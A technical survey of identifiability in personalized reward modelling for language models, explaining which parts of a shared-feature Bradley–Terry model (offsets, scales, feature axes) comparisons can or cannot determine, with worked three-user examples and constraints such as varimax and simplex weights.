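# Identifiability of shared representations in multi-user preference learning

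## The shared-feature model and what recovering it means

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people value from the choices they make. Its best-known use is in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which one they prefer. They use these choices to fit a reward model, a function that scores every response and tends to give preferred responses higher scores. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

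Preference learning usually fits one reward model for everybody. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question that splits people 51 to 49. A system that always gives the majority's answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, and a system that gives each answer in proportion to its popularity leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. Multi-user preference learning instead fits a separate score for each person. Few people will answer thousands of questions, so many methods assume that everyone judges responses by the same short list of features, such as brevity and formality, and that people differ only in how they weight them. Developers have to infer both the features and the weights from people's choices. Identifiability is the question of whether those choices contain enough information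 to do so.

### The data and the model

Each record holds a user u, a prompt x, two responses A and B, and the user's choice between them. Data collectors have to do little beyond ordinary practice to record this. As Barreto and colleagues point out, they only have to keep an anonymous ID for whoever made each choice.

To get from scores to choices, most of this work relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r_u(x, y) for the reward that user u gives response y to prompt x. Then

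P(u prefers A to B) = σ(r_u(x, A) − r_u(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. A reward difference of 0 gives A a 50% chance of being chosen, a difference of 1 gives it 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. Because choices are random under Bradley–Terry, how often someone picks A reveals the size of the reward difference as well as the order of the rewards. If people always chose the response with the higher reward, their answers would reveal only the order.

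The shared-feature assumption concerns the reward itself:

r_u(x, y) = w_u·φ(x, y).

The shared feature map φ is a function, common to all users, that turns a prompt and a response into k numbers. The user vector w_u holds the k weights that user u puts on those numbers, and the dot means multiply matching entries and add. In practice, a pre-trained model first turns the text into an embedding e(x, y), a list of d numbers, and φ compresses that list to k numbers. The simplest choice is linear, φ(x, y) = V e(x, y), where V is a k × d matrix, but a small neural network can replace the linear map. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings with d = 4,096, while k is usually a few dozen at most.

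The log-odds of a choice, log(p/(1 − p)), equal w_u·(φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)), because taking log-odds inverts the logistic function. The log-odds matrix contains these values, with one row per user and one column per response pair. It is the product of a matrix of user vectors and a matrix of feature differences, so its rank is at most k, however many users there are. Each user's row is a linear combination of the k rows of the feature-difference matrix.

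### Three users and two pairs

Suppose the features are brevity and formality, in that order. User 1 has the vector (1, 0) and cares only about brevity, user 2 has (0, 1) and cares only about formality, and user 3 has (1, 1). In the first response pair, A is one unit briefer than B and just as formal, a feature difference of (1, 0). In the second pair A is two units more formal and equally brief, a difference of (0, 2). The log-odds matrix is then:

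| | Pair 1: (1, 0) | Pair 2: (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| User 1: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| User 2: (0, 1) | 0 | 2 |
| User 3: (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |

User 1 picks A in the first pair with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and User 3 picks A in the second pair with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88.

User 3's row is the sum of the other two. If k is 2, that relation must hold for every other pair, including pairs user 3 has never seen. For example, if users 1 and 2 have log-odds of 0.5 and −1.5 on a third pair, user 3's log-odds must be −1, which means a 27% chance of choosing A. This calculation doesn't require the feature values or the names "brevity" and "formality".

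### Why pooling users saves data

A developer who fitted a separate linear reward to each of N users would have d weights to learn per user, Nd in all. With a shared linear map there are dk numbers in the map and k per user, roughly dk + Nk. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, make this comparison when they bound how much data the two approaches need. For 1,000 users, 4,096-number embeddings and 8 features, it is about 4.1 million numbers against 41,000. (With no more users than features there is no saving at all.)

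Their error bound shows where the gain comes from. One term reflects uncertainty about the model as a whole, and it shrinks as answers from all users accumulate. Another reflects uncertainty about one person's k weights, and only that person's own answers reduce it. For a new user, the developers can freeze φ and fit the k weights by ordinary logistic regression, which has no false optima. All of this assumes that people's true rewards have the shared form, as Park and colleagues state.

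### Identification, estimation and prediction

Under the standard statistical definition, summarised by Basse and Bojinov (2020) in *A general theory of identification*, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of the data. Identifiability therefore concerns what unlimited data could determine. Basse and Bojinov also ask whether quantities other than parameters can be identified. The shared-feature model needs a definition that covers such quantities, because a user's reward differences can be identifiable even when φ and w_u separately are not. The natural extension is to call any quantity identifiable if it has the same value under all parameter values that produce the same data distribution.

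Estimating the model from finite data brings its own difficulties. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that fitting φ and the user vectors together is unstable, because the two multiply each other and the likelihood has many local optima. A method can therefore miss features that the data do determine. To reduce the instability, they started from a singular value decomposition of the observed choices, a standard way of extracting the few strongest patterns in a table.

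Good predictions are not evidence that a model has found the right features, because two different feature maps that lead to the same user rewards predict equally well. The usual score, accuracy on held-out pairs, is also fairly lenient, since it depends only on whether the predicted reward difference has the right sign. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports a separate measure of recovery alongside accuracy. It uses simulated users whose true reward directions are known, and gives the share whose recovered direction is closer to their own true direction than to any other user's.

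"Unlimited data" must also specify whether the number of raters or the number of answers per rater grows. Barreto and colleagues bound the gap between a reward model's loss on its training data and its loss on the whole population. Their bound goes to zero as the number of raters grows, but with a fixed set of raters it levels off at a positive constant, however many answers each gives. Unlimited answers from twenty people may therefore determine those people's preferences without determining a twenty-first person's.

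### Four things one might want to recover

"Recovering the model" can mean at least four things, and they get harder in roughly this order.

1. Each user's reward differences, meaning the entries of the log-odds matrix. If a user could answer the same pair over and over, the frequency of each choice would give the entry directly. For pairs the user never answered, the entry has to come from other users through the low rank, as it did for user 3. These differences are all that anyone needs to predict choices.

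2. The space spanned by the features, meaning the set of all rewards that some user vector could produce. With a linear map this is a k-dimensional subspace of the embedding space. Developers who want to serve new users need it, since it tells them which tastes the model can represent. In the example they would learn that tastes vary in two directions and which two-dimensional slice of the embedding space holds them.

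3. The features up to a change of basis, meaning a map Rφ, where R is some unknown invertible k × k matrix, the same for every user, prompt and response. Each user vector changes by the matching inverse transform.

4. The individual axes and their meaning, meaning the knowledge that the first feature is brevity and the second formality.

For a linear map, knowing the space is nearly equivalent to knowing the features up to a change of basis, because any basis of the space will serve. The two can differ when φ is an unrestricted function and different groups of people answer different pairs. The developers might then know the space for each set of pairs but be unable to align the coordinates across sets. If the same R applies to all pairs, it preserves linear relations between users, so user 3 is still the sum of users 1 and 2, but it generally changes lengths and angles, so two users who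 look similar in one basis can look quite different in another. Park and colleagues obtain a stronger result in which R only rotates or reflects, which preserves angles. They do so partly by assuming that feature maps that fit equally well differ only by such an R, which they prove for linear maps with orthonormal rows.

Eldagla and colleagues note that when weights can take any sign and size, the feature space and the user rewards are identifiable, but the individual features, which are the axes of that space, are not, because a change of basis leaves every choice probability the same. Even if the axes were known, they would still have to be named, and the comparisons don't label them. Yet papers in this area often describe their features as though the data revealed the axes and their meanings. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM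 Personalization* (2026) presents each shared function as scoring a distinct style, such as conciseness or formality. That may well be true of a given fitted model, but establishing it takes constraints or evidence beyond the bare model.

### Where the model comes from

Psychologists developed factor analysis in the early 1900s to explain people's scores on many tests by a few hidden factors. They soon found that rotating the factors does not change the fit. Recommender systems revived the idea of hidden factors as collaborative filtering, which factors a large, mostly empty table of users and films into a short vector for each user and each film, then uses the vectors to fill the gaps.

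*Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (Negahban, Oh and colleagues, 2017) develops the model for comparisons. Each user i has a hidden vector u_i of length r, each item j has a hidden vector v_j, and the user's utility for the item is their inner product. User i then prefers item j to item l with probability e^(u_i·v_j)/(e^(u_i·v_j) + e^(u_i·v_l)), which is Bradley–Terry with a personal reward. If all users share one vector, this reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If each user's vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, like those of users 1 and 2 above, the population divides into r types. The paper justifies a small r on the grounds that shoppers' choices depend on a few factors, such as quality, price and aesthetics, even though the analyst does not know which.

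Searching directly for a low-rank utility matrix is computationally hard, so Negahban and colleagues replaced the rank with the sum of the matrix's singular values, which makes the problem convex. They proved that for d1 users, d2 items and a matrix of rank r, on the order of r(d1 + d2) comparisons, times a logarithmic factor, are enough for an accurate estimate. No method can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. A rank-r matrix has r(d1 + d2) − r² degrees of freedom, and the subtracted r² is the number of entries in a change of basis. The theorem guarantees an accurate estimate of the utility matrix, and therefore of reward differences. Negahban and colleagues also suggest using the learned vectors to measure how similar users or items are, which requires a stronger guarantee because distances between vectors depend on the basis.

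In this model each item has its own free vector, so the model cannot predict preferences about an item that nobody has compared. This prevents it from being applied directly to language models. Bose and colleagues treat every prompt and response a language model could handle as an item. With a vocabulary of at least 32,000 tokens and thousands of positions, there are too many items to give each its own vector. Replacing each item's vector with a function of its text, φ(x, y), solves this problem and gives the shared-feature model its present form.

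### Who relies on it now, and for what

In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) describes the standard model in personalisation research as a shared representation with a set of linear weights for each user. Several groups arrived at this model at about the same time, but they have different goals for it.

Shenfeld and colleagues, who developed PReF, want shared functions that let them estimate a new user's weights from 10 to 20 well-chosen answers, so that they can steer a language model's output to that person. In principle, any basis of the right space would serve this purpose. They encountered the ambiguity during training, when either the features or the weights grew very large, and added a penalty on the size of the user vectors to prevent this. In LoRe, Bose and colleagues require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. They judge the result by its accuracy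 on new pairs, both for users in the training data and for new users, so they need to recover only the signs of reward differences.

Barreto and colleagues call the same architecture a reward-feature model and go further, writing that each feature can be read as a criterion people use. Their main experiment simulated raters who like or dislike each of 13 known features, so they could have checked this interpretation directly. They instead report how well the model predicts the choices of 500 new simulated users.

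*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as a weighted mixture of a few prototypes. One version of the model scores responses by an inner product, and Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of the shared-feature model. The other scores responses by their distance from the user's ideal point, an approach that *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces to psychometrics and political science. Both are meant to predict the preferences of known and new users.

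Eldagla and colleagues mainly aim to interpret the learned model. They split each user vector into a population part and a per-user deviation, and they interpret only the resulting reward directions, which do not depend on the choice of basis. Kang aims only for the model to rank the best response first for each user, which is a weaker goal than any of the four targets. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* treats the assumption of a common representation as too restrictive and instead looks for low-rank structure in the parameters of all the users' reward models taken together.

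## What comparisons leave undetermined: offset, scale and choice of axes

Even if every user answered every response pair often enough for developers to know the log-odds matrix exactly, they could not work out φ and the user vectors, because three changes to the model leave the matrix unchanged. Developers could add a prompt-specific constant to a user's rewards, lengthen a user's vector while assuming that the user answers more noisily, or mix the features together and adjust the user vectors to compensate. If the users and response pairs are varied enough, no other changes leave the matrix the same.

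### Offset: rewards have no zero point

Take one user and one prompt, and add the same number c(x, u) to the reward of every response to that prompt. The difference between any two of those rewards stays the same:

(r_u(x, A) + c(x, u)) − (r_u(x, B) + c(x, u)) = r_u(x, A) − r_u(x, B).

Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so no number of comparisons can determine an offset c(x, u) added to all of user u's rewards for prompt x. In the shared-feature model, adding a vector b(x) to the features of every response to prompt x creates such an offset, equal to w_u·b(x) for user u.

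The offset doesn't affect a choice among responses to one prompt, but it does affect comparisons of scores across prompts. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) encounters this problem when learning from a large pool of unrated responses. The method scores each response for a given user and converts the score into an estimated probability that the user would have chosen it. If the estimate is confident enough, the method trains on it as though the user had answered. Because these responses are unpaired, the method has to compare their scores with scores from other prompts.

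Their example has two prompts. On the first, a model scores the preferred response 101 and the rejected one 100. On the second, it scores them 1 and 0. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores 99 points higher than the preferred response to the second. If one draws a preferred and a rejected response independently from these pairs, the preferred one scores higher in only three of the four combinations.

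As a remedy, Xu and colleagues penalise the squared mean of the two scores in each labelled pair, which pulls both pairs in the example towards (0.5, −0.5). They prove that the expected logistic loss across prompts exceeds the ordinary within-pair loss by at most a quarter of the variance of the pair means. They then tested the remedy on HelpSteer2, where simulated users weight human ratings of responses, and on Reddit TLDR, where real people chose between summaries. Centring alone changed accuracy for users in the training data by at most 0.1 points, which is what one would expect if comparisons carry no information about the offset. Training on the unrated responses without centring cost those users 2.9 to 6.5 points, whereas with centring it gained them 0.5 to 1.8 points. (New users gained less, between nothing and 0.6 points.)

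But centring sets a zero point that may not match how the user feels. A user might love both responses to one prompt and hate both responses to another, and centring would treat the two pairs alike. Kang instead subtracts from φ(x, y) its average over a reference model's responses to x. The user's reward then measures how much better a response is than the reference model's average response to the same prompt, but we still can't tell from it which prompt's responses the user liked more.

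A linear feature map uses one matrix V for all prompts, so it has no free offset if the embedding differences of the compared pairs span the whole embedding space. Xu and colleagues used a linear map on 4,096-dimensional embeddings, but in HelpSteer2 their 50 training users supplied 50 pairs each, and 2,500 differences cannot span 4,096 dimensions. Adding directions to V that no training pair tests can therefore raise or lower all the scores for a prompt. Even with enough pairs, the zero point would come from the assumption of linearity, and no user would have confirmed it. *ResponseRank* (2025) similarly warns that scores from reward models in general are comparable only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

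### Scale: strong preferences look like consistent answers

Some people answer more carelessly than others. A model can allow for this by giving each user a consistency parameter β_u, which makes the log-odds of choosing A over B equal to β_u w_u·(φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)). Doubling w_u and halving β_u leaves these log-odds unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model sets β_u to 1 for everyone, so the length of a fitted user vector combines how much the user cares with how consistently the user answers.

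User 3 in the running example has the vector (1, 1) and picks A in the second pair 88% of the time. A user with the vector (0.5, 0.5) would pick it 73% of the time. The second user may care half as much about brevity and formality, or may care just as much but click carelessly. Comparisons can't distinguish these cases. This matters to anyone who adds up rewards across users, because the sum gives careful clickers more influence.

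If answers contain no noise, comparisons cannot determine even the combined quantity. *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons* (2020) studies such a case, in which people prefer whatever lies closest to their ideal point, and notes that comparisons can at best determine the distance metric up to a constant factor.

To separate preference from noise, developers need another kind of data. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give every response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, both learned. They prove that comparisons stay the same if one adds a constant to every r, or multiplies every r and s by the same positive number. They then add two yes-or-no labels for single responses, saying whether the quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and whether it exceeds a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal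 quantiles of the two "yes" probabilities, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

With thresholds 0 and 1 and "yes" probabilities of 84% and 50%, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so r and s are both about 1. Fang and colleagues obtained their labels from other reward models and from language-model judges, and fitted one reward for the whole population. Applying the idea to individuals would require ratings from each user and the assumption that "good" means the same thing to all of them.

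From here on, β_u is 1 for everyone.

### Axes: any invertible mixture of the features fits equally well

In a change of basis by an invertible matrix R, φ becomes Rφ and each w_u becomes R⁻ᵀw_u, where R⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of R. Rewards stay the same, because

(R⁻ᵀw_u)·(Rφ) = w_uᵀR⁻¹Rφ = w_u·φ.

With R = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] in the three-user example, the first new feature is brevity plus formality, and the second is formality alone.

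| | Original axes | After R |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| User 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| User 3 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Pair 1, feature difference | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Pair 2, feature difference | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Cosine between users 1 and 2 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Cosine between users 1 and 3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cosine between users 2 and 3 | 0.71 | 0 |

The log-odds are the same as before. For instance, user 1's log-odds on pair 2 are 1 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 0, and user 3's are 1 × 2 + 0 × 2 = 2. But users 1 and 2, who had unrelated tastes on the original axes, now seem to disagree, and user 3, who cared about both features, now seems to care about only one.

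Clustering also depends on the choice of axes, even though changing the axes doesn't change anyone's preferences. On the original axes, user 3 is equally far from users 1 and 2. After R, user 3 is closer to user 1, so an algorithm that looks for two groups would put users 1 and 3 together. With [[1, 0], [1, 1]] in place of R, it would group user 3 with user 2 instead.

### With enough variety, nothing else is free

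Under two conditions on variety, the offset and the change of basis are the only ambiguities left. The change of basis therefore matters more than it would if it were one of many.

Suppose two models, (φ, w) and (φ′, w′), each have k features and give the same choice probabilities for every user and every response pair in some collection. Let δ_p and δ′_p be the feature differences of pair p in the two models. If the user vectors and the feature differences in the first model each span all k dimensions, then a single invertible matrix R satisfies δ′_p = Rδ_p for every pair and w′_u = R⁻ᵀw_u for every user.

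The proof takes four steps.

1. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so w′_u·δ′_p = w_u·δ_p for every user and pair.
2. Pick k users whose vectors in the first model are linearly independent, and stack those vectors as the rows of a matrix W. Pick k pairs with linearly independent differences, and make these the columns of a matrix D. Build W′ and D′ from the same users and pairs in the second model. Step 1 gives W′D′ = WD. The right-hand side is a product of invertible matrices, so W′ must be invertible as well.
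3. Step 1 also gives W′δ′_p = Wδ_p for every pair p in the collection, including those outside D. Hence δ′_p = Rδ_p with R = W′⁻¹W.
4. For any user u, substituting this into step 1 gives (Rᵀw′_u)·δ_p = w_u·δ_p for every pair. The δ_p span all k dimensions, so Rᵀw′_u = w_u, which is the same as w′_u = R⁻ᵀw_u.

If comparisons link all the responses to a prompt x, directly or through other responses, then φ′(x, y) = Rφ(x, y) + b(x) for some vector b(x). This offset is the same for every response to x, so it cancels in feature differences.

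This argument adapts one from *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020), which studies neural networks that choose an answer from a list by taking dot products between a context vector and a vector for each candidate. In preference learning, the user corresponds to the context and the responses to the candidates. The paper assumes enough variety in both models, but step 2 shows that when the two have the same k, variety in one guarantees it in the other.

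The proof treats φ as a table with k entries for each response and doesn't depend on how φ computes them, so φ can be a linear map, a neural network or anything else. This generality means that R connects the two models only on responses in the collection. Two networks could agree up to R on every response that people compared and still disagree about a new one. Ruling that out requires assumptions about φ, such as linearity. The theorem also assumes that every entry of the log-odds matrix is known, while in a real dataset most users have answered only a small fraction of the pairs.

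### What goes wrong when the variety is missing

If every user ignored formality, as user 1 does, all the user vectors would be multiples of (1, 0). We could then replace the formality feature with humour, word count or random numbers without changing any predictions. Step 2 fails here because no two users have linearly independent vectors. The feature maps before and after the replacement need not be linear transformations of each other.

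Now suppose that every pair shown to the three original users differs only in brevity. Users 1 and 3 then behave identically, and user 3's weight on formality could be anything. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) proves that, even when the features are known, comparisons determine the weights if and only if the feature differences of the compared pairs span the whole feature space.

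The two failures can also combine. Suppose the features are brevity, formality and humour. Users differ in how they weight brevity and formality but give humour no weight, while the pairs differ in brevity and humour but never in formality. The users and the pairs each span two dimensions, but only brevity affects choices, so the log-odds matrix has rank 1.

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, work out the general case for language models that predict the next word, which use the same kind of dot product. They project each vector onto the part that the dot product uses, and call the number of dimensions in that part the model's effective complexity. In preference learning this is the rank of the log-odds matrix. Two models that give the same probabilities must have the same effective complexity. An invertible linear map relates their projected vectors, even if the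 models have different numbers of features, but the discarded parts are arbitrary.

Missing variety doesn't harm predictions for the same users on the same pairs, but it can harm predictions for a new user who cares about formality or a new pair that differs in it. With finite data, a direction in which users barely vary can be almost as hard to learn as one in which they don't vary at all.

### Which quantities one can interpret

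When both spans are full, every exact fit with k features agrees on some quantities and can disagree on others.

| Quantity | Same in every exact fit? |
|---|---|
| A user's reward difference between two responses to one prompt | Yes |
| A user's ranking of the responses to one prompt | Yes |
| Linear relations between users, such as user 3 = user 1 + user 2 | Yes |
| The space of rewards that the features can produce, ignoring offsets | Yes |
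| With a linear map, a user's reward direction Vᵀw_u in embedding space | Yes, if the embedding differences span that space |
| A user's reward for a single response | No, because of the offset |
| How much a user cares, separately from how consistently the user answers | No, because of the scale |
| An individual feature, or a user's weight on it | No, because of R |
| The sign of a weight, or whether it is zero | No, because of R |
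| Lengths, distances, cosines and clusters of user vectors | No, because of R |

Naming a feature from the raw fit has the same problem. With a linear map, researchers might compare each row of V with an embedding direction for some concept, such as confidence. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable R can change the cosine similarity between the two without changing any prediction. A row of V can be any non-zero vector in the fitted space, so a close match with a concept may only reflect the axes that training happened to reach. Where they need interpretable axes, they start from the principal axes of the per-user deviations in embedding space, which a change of basis does not affect.

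Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, suggest comparing recommender-system users by their predicted scores for items instead of by their hidden vectors. For preference data, that means comparing rows of the log-odds matrix. The three users' rows are (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2), so the cosine is 0 between users 1 and 2, 0.45 between users 1 and 3, and 0.89 between users 2 and 3. Changing R does not alter these values, but changing the choice of pairs can. User 3 looks more like user 2 than like user 1 only because the second pair has the larger feature difference. This dependence seems reasonable, since an analyst can choose pairs that represent the intended use.

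### Does penalising the length of the vectors help?

Many methods add an L2 penalty, a term proportional to the squared length of the fitted vectors. Whether this penalty removes the freedom in R depends on which vectors it penalizes.

A penalty on rewards does not narrow the choice of axes, because changing the axes by R leaves rewards unchanged. Eldagla and colleagues penalise the population and per-user parts of the reward direction in this way. Steck and colleagues show how arbitrary the hidden vectors can become under such a penalty. In one extreme case, an allowed rescaling of the axes makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly zero. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, three rescalings of the same fitted model gave identical predictions but very different item similarities.

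Shenfeld and colleagues penalise only the user vectors in PReF and write that this addresses the scale ambiguity, but the penalty alone does not remove the ambiguity from the mathematical objective. Multiplying φ by 10 and dividing every user vector by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged and reduces the penalty by a factor of 100. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as one likes, so there is no best scale unless something else limits the size of φ.

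In practice, training stops long before the features become infinite. PReF uses a penalty weight of 0.02 and runs for 500 or 1,000 gradient steps. It starts from a decomposition UΣVᵀ and splits the singular values evenly, assigning UΣ^(1/2) to the users and Σ^(1/2)Vᵀ to the pairs (this V is unrelated to the feature map). The penalty may well keep training stable, but the final axes depend on the starting point, the length of training and the data.

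Penalising both factors does produce a definite scale. Consider the total squared length of the user vectors and the feature differences, with the log-odds held fixed. Making one set shorter makes the other longer, so the total has a minimum. At the minimum, the sum of w_u w_uᵀ over users equals the sum of δ_p δ_pᵀ over pairs. Call this common matrix G. Applying a further R changes the total from 2 trace(G) to

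trace(G(P + P⁻¹)), where P = RᵀR.

Each eigenvalue p of P is positive, and p + 1/p is at least 2, with equality only at p = 1. When both spans are full, G has no zero directions, so the total stays at its minimum only if P is the identity matrix. That makes R a rotation or a reflection. (With a penalty on the user vectors alone, the total would be trace(GP⁻¹), which R can make as small as one likes.)

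Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so cosines between user vectors become unique, as Steck and colleagues found for the corresponding recommender model. Fixing every vector's length during training has a similar effect if the vectors are varied enough. Bouhsine (2026) stresses in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that normalising them only after training does not. The individual axes can still rotate, and determining them requires other constraints, such as non-negative or sparse weights.

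Rotation is also the one freedom that doesn't affect how PReF names features. Shenfeld and colleagues found the principal components of the fitted features and asked GPT-4 to describe the responses at the two ends of each, which gave labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". Rotating φ rotates the components with it, so every response keeps its position along them, but stretching φ can produce different components and therefore different labels.

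Even a unique cosine is not necessarily meaningful, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique solution gives the best measure of similarity. The running example suggests a reason to doubt that it does. If we fit only users 1 and 2 on the two pairs, with a very light penalty on both factors, the cosine between them is 0. If we add user 3, it becomes about −0.25, even though users 1 and 2 have not changed their answers.

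## Constraints that fix the individual axes

To recover brevity and formality rather than mixtures of them, a method has to rule out every change of basis R except those that reorder, rescale or flip the features. Comparisons alone cannot do this, however many there are, so the method has to add an assumption about the features or the users. The assumption may single out one basis among all those that fit equally well, but that basis gives the axes people judge by only if the population meets the assumption.

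### Orthonormal features

If the map is linear, φ(x, y) = V e(x, y), we can require the rows of V to be orthonormal, so that VVᵀ = I. A change of basis R turns V into RV, whose rows are orthonormal only if RRᵀ = I, so R must be a rotation or a reflection. The requirement excludes no rewards, because every k-dimensional space has an orthonormal basis. But the features people use may not be orthogonal. If brevity and informality point in similar directions in embedding space, for example, no orthonormal basis has an axis for each.

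A constraint on the users' weights can remove the remaining rotations. Let M be the average of w_u w_uᵀ over users, and require M to be diagonal, so that the weights on any two different features have an average product of zero. A rotation R turns M into RMRᵀ, which is diagonal only if the rows of R are eigenvectors of M. When the diagonal entries of M all differ, its eigenvectors all lie along the coordinate axes, so R can only reorder or flip the features. When two entries are equal, any rotation in the plane of those two features remains possible.

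A suitable population would have unrelated tastes of clearly different strengths. Users 1 and 2 from the running example, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), give M equal to half the identity matrix, so every rotation is allowed. Adding user 3, with vector (1, 1), gives M = [[2/3, 1/3], [1/3, 2/3]]. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 1/3, so the axes are now unique, but they are the blends "brevity plus formality" and "brevity minus formality". The principal components that Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name could also be blends, because responses don't necessarily vary most along the features people use.

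### Rotating the axes after fitting

Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, is another rule for choosing a rotation. The analyst first transforms the fitted user vectors so that weights on different features are uncorrelated and equally spread, which leaves only a rotation open. Varimax then picks the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared weights, summed over features. This sum is high when each feature has a few users with large weights and many with weights near zero. Eldagla and colleagues apply varimax to the principal axes of their per-user deviations.

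Data can reveal the orientation of the cloud of user vectors if users' weights on different features are independent and not Gaussian. This follows from a theorem of Maxwell's that the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after every rotation. Statisticians have long objected that the choice of rotation is only a convention because it changes no prediction, and Anderson and Rubin proved in 1956 that all rotations fit equally well if the hidden factors are Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, point out that the objection depends on the factors being Gaussian.

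Varimax finds that orientation, given unlimited data, when each weight has a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance; it equals 3 for a Gaussian, and heavy tails raise it. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3. Varimax would therefore work for a population in which each feature matters to fewer than one user in six, independently of the other features. The *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sufficient sample size that increases with 1/(κ − 3)², and so grows quickly as the kurtosis κ approaches 3, but it leaves open whether less data would be enough.

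Varimax can also return a definite wrong answer. Suppose all users care equally strongly about brevity and formality, but each user may like or dislike either one, and the user vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) occur in equal numbers. The weights are independent, but their kurtosis is 1. On the true axes, the fourth powers of a user's two weights add up to 2. After a 45-degree rotation, every user has one weight of ±√2 and one of zero, so the fourth powers add up to 4. Varimax therefore selects the rotated axes, which describe users by how much they like "brief and formal" or "brief and informal" responses.

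### Non-negative weights that sum to one

In LoRe, Bose and colleagues use non-negative weights that sum to one, so each user's reward is a weighted average of k basis rewards. The basis rewards are the corners of a simplex (a line segment for k = 2, a triangle for k = 3), and every user's reward lies within it. Eldagla and colleagues drop the constraint and write that doing so loses identifiability, which suggests that LoRe had it.

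The constraint does rule out many changes of basis, but it never gives uniqueness on its own. Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, show this by enlarging the simplex. Let φ̄ be the average of the k features. For any α > 0, replace

φ_j by (1 + α)φ_j − αφ̄, and w_{u,j} by (w_{u,j} + α/k)/(1 + α).

The new weights are still non-negative and sum to one, and every reward stays the same. With two features and α = 1, the new features are 1.5 × brevity − 0.5 × formality and 1.5 × formality − 0.5 × brevity. A user who cares only about brevity has weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on these new features.

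LoRe's published objective contains only the logistic loss and the simplex constraint, so it has no term that favours the original simplex over the enlarged one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* also uses simplex weights and adds a penalty that keeps its preference bases apart. The penalty discourages duplicate bases, but it doesn't select the right simplex either.

One remedy is to choose the smallest simplex that contains all the users, by minimising the determinant of VVᵀ. Vu Thanh and colleagues cite a theorem that this recovers the features, up to their order, if the rows of V are linearly independent and the user vectors are "sufficiently scattered". The main part of that condition is that the convex hull of the users' weights must contain the largest ball that fits inside the simplex of possible weights. The ball's centre is the point where all weights equal 1/k,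 and its squared radius is 1/(k − 1) − 1/k. A further mild condition rules out borderline cases. Each feature therefore needs at least k − 1 users who give it a weight of exactly zero.

With two features, the ball fills the whole segment, so the population must include someone who cares only about brevity and someone who cares only about formality. With three features, the ball is the circle inscribed in a triangle, and the population no longer needs users who care about only one feature. Suppose there are six users, one for each possible ranking of the features, and each splits their weight unevenly between their top two and ignores the third. They are sufficiently scattered if each gives more than two-thirds of the weight to their favourite.

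If they split it 60 to 40 instead, the smallest triangle has the wrong corners:

| True weights (brevity, formality, humour) | Weights in the smallest triangle |
|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | (0, 0.25, 0.75) |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0.75) |
| (0.6, 0, 0.4) | (0, 0.75, 0.25) |
| (0.4, 0, 0.6) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) |
| (0, 0.6, 0.4) | (0.75, 0, 0.25) |
| (0, 0.4, 0.6) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |

Each new feature gives positive weight to two of the true features and negative weight to the third. The last one, for example, is 0.6 × brevity + 0.6 × formality − 0.2 × humour. These features span only 64% of the original volume. In the new weights, everyone gives 75% to their favourite, so the theorem applies to the new features and the wrong answer is the unique minimum.

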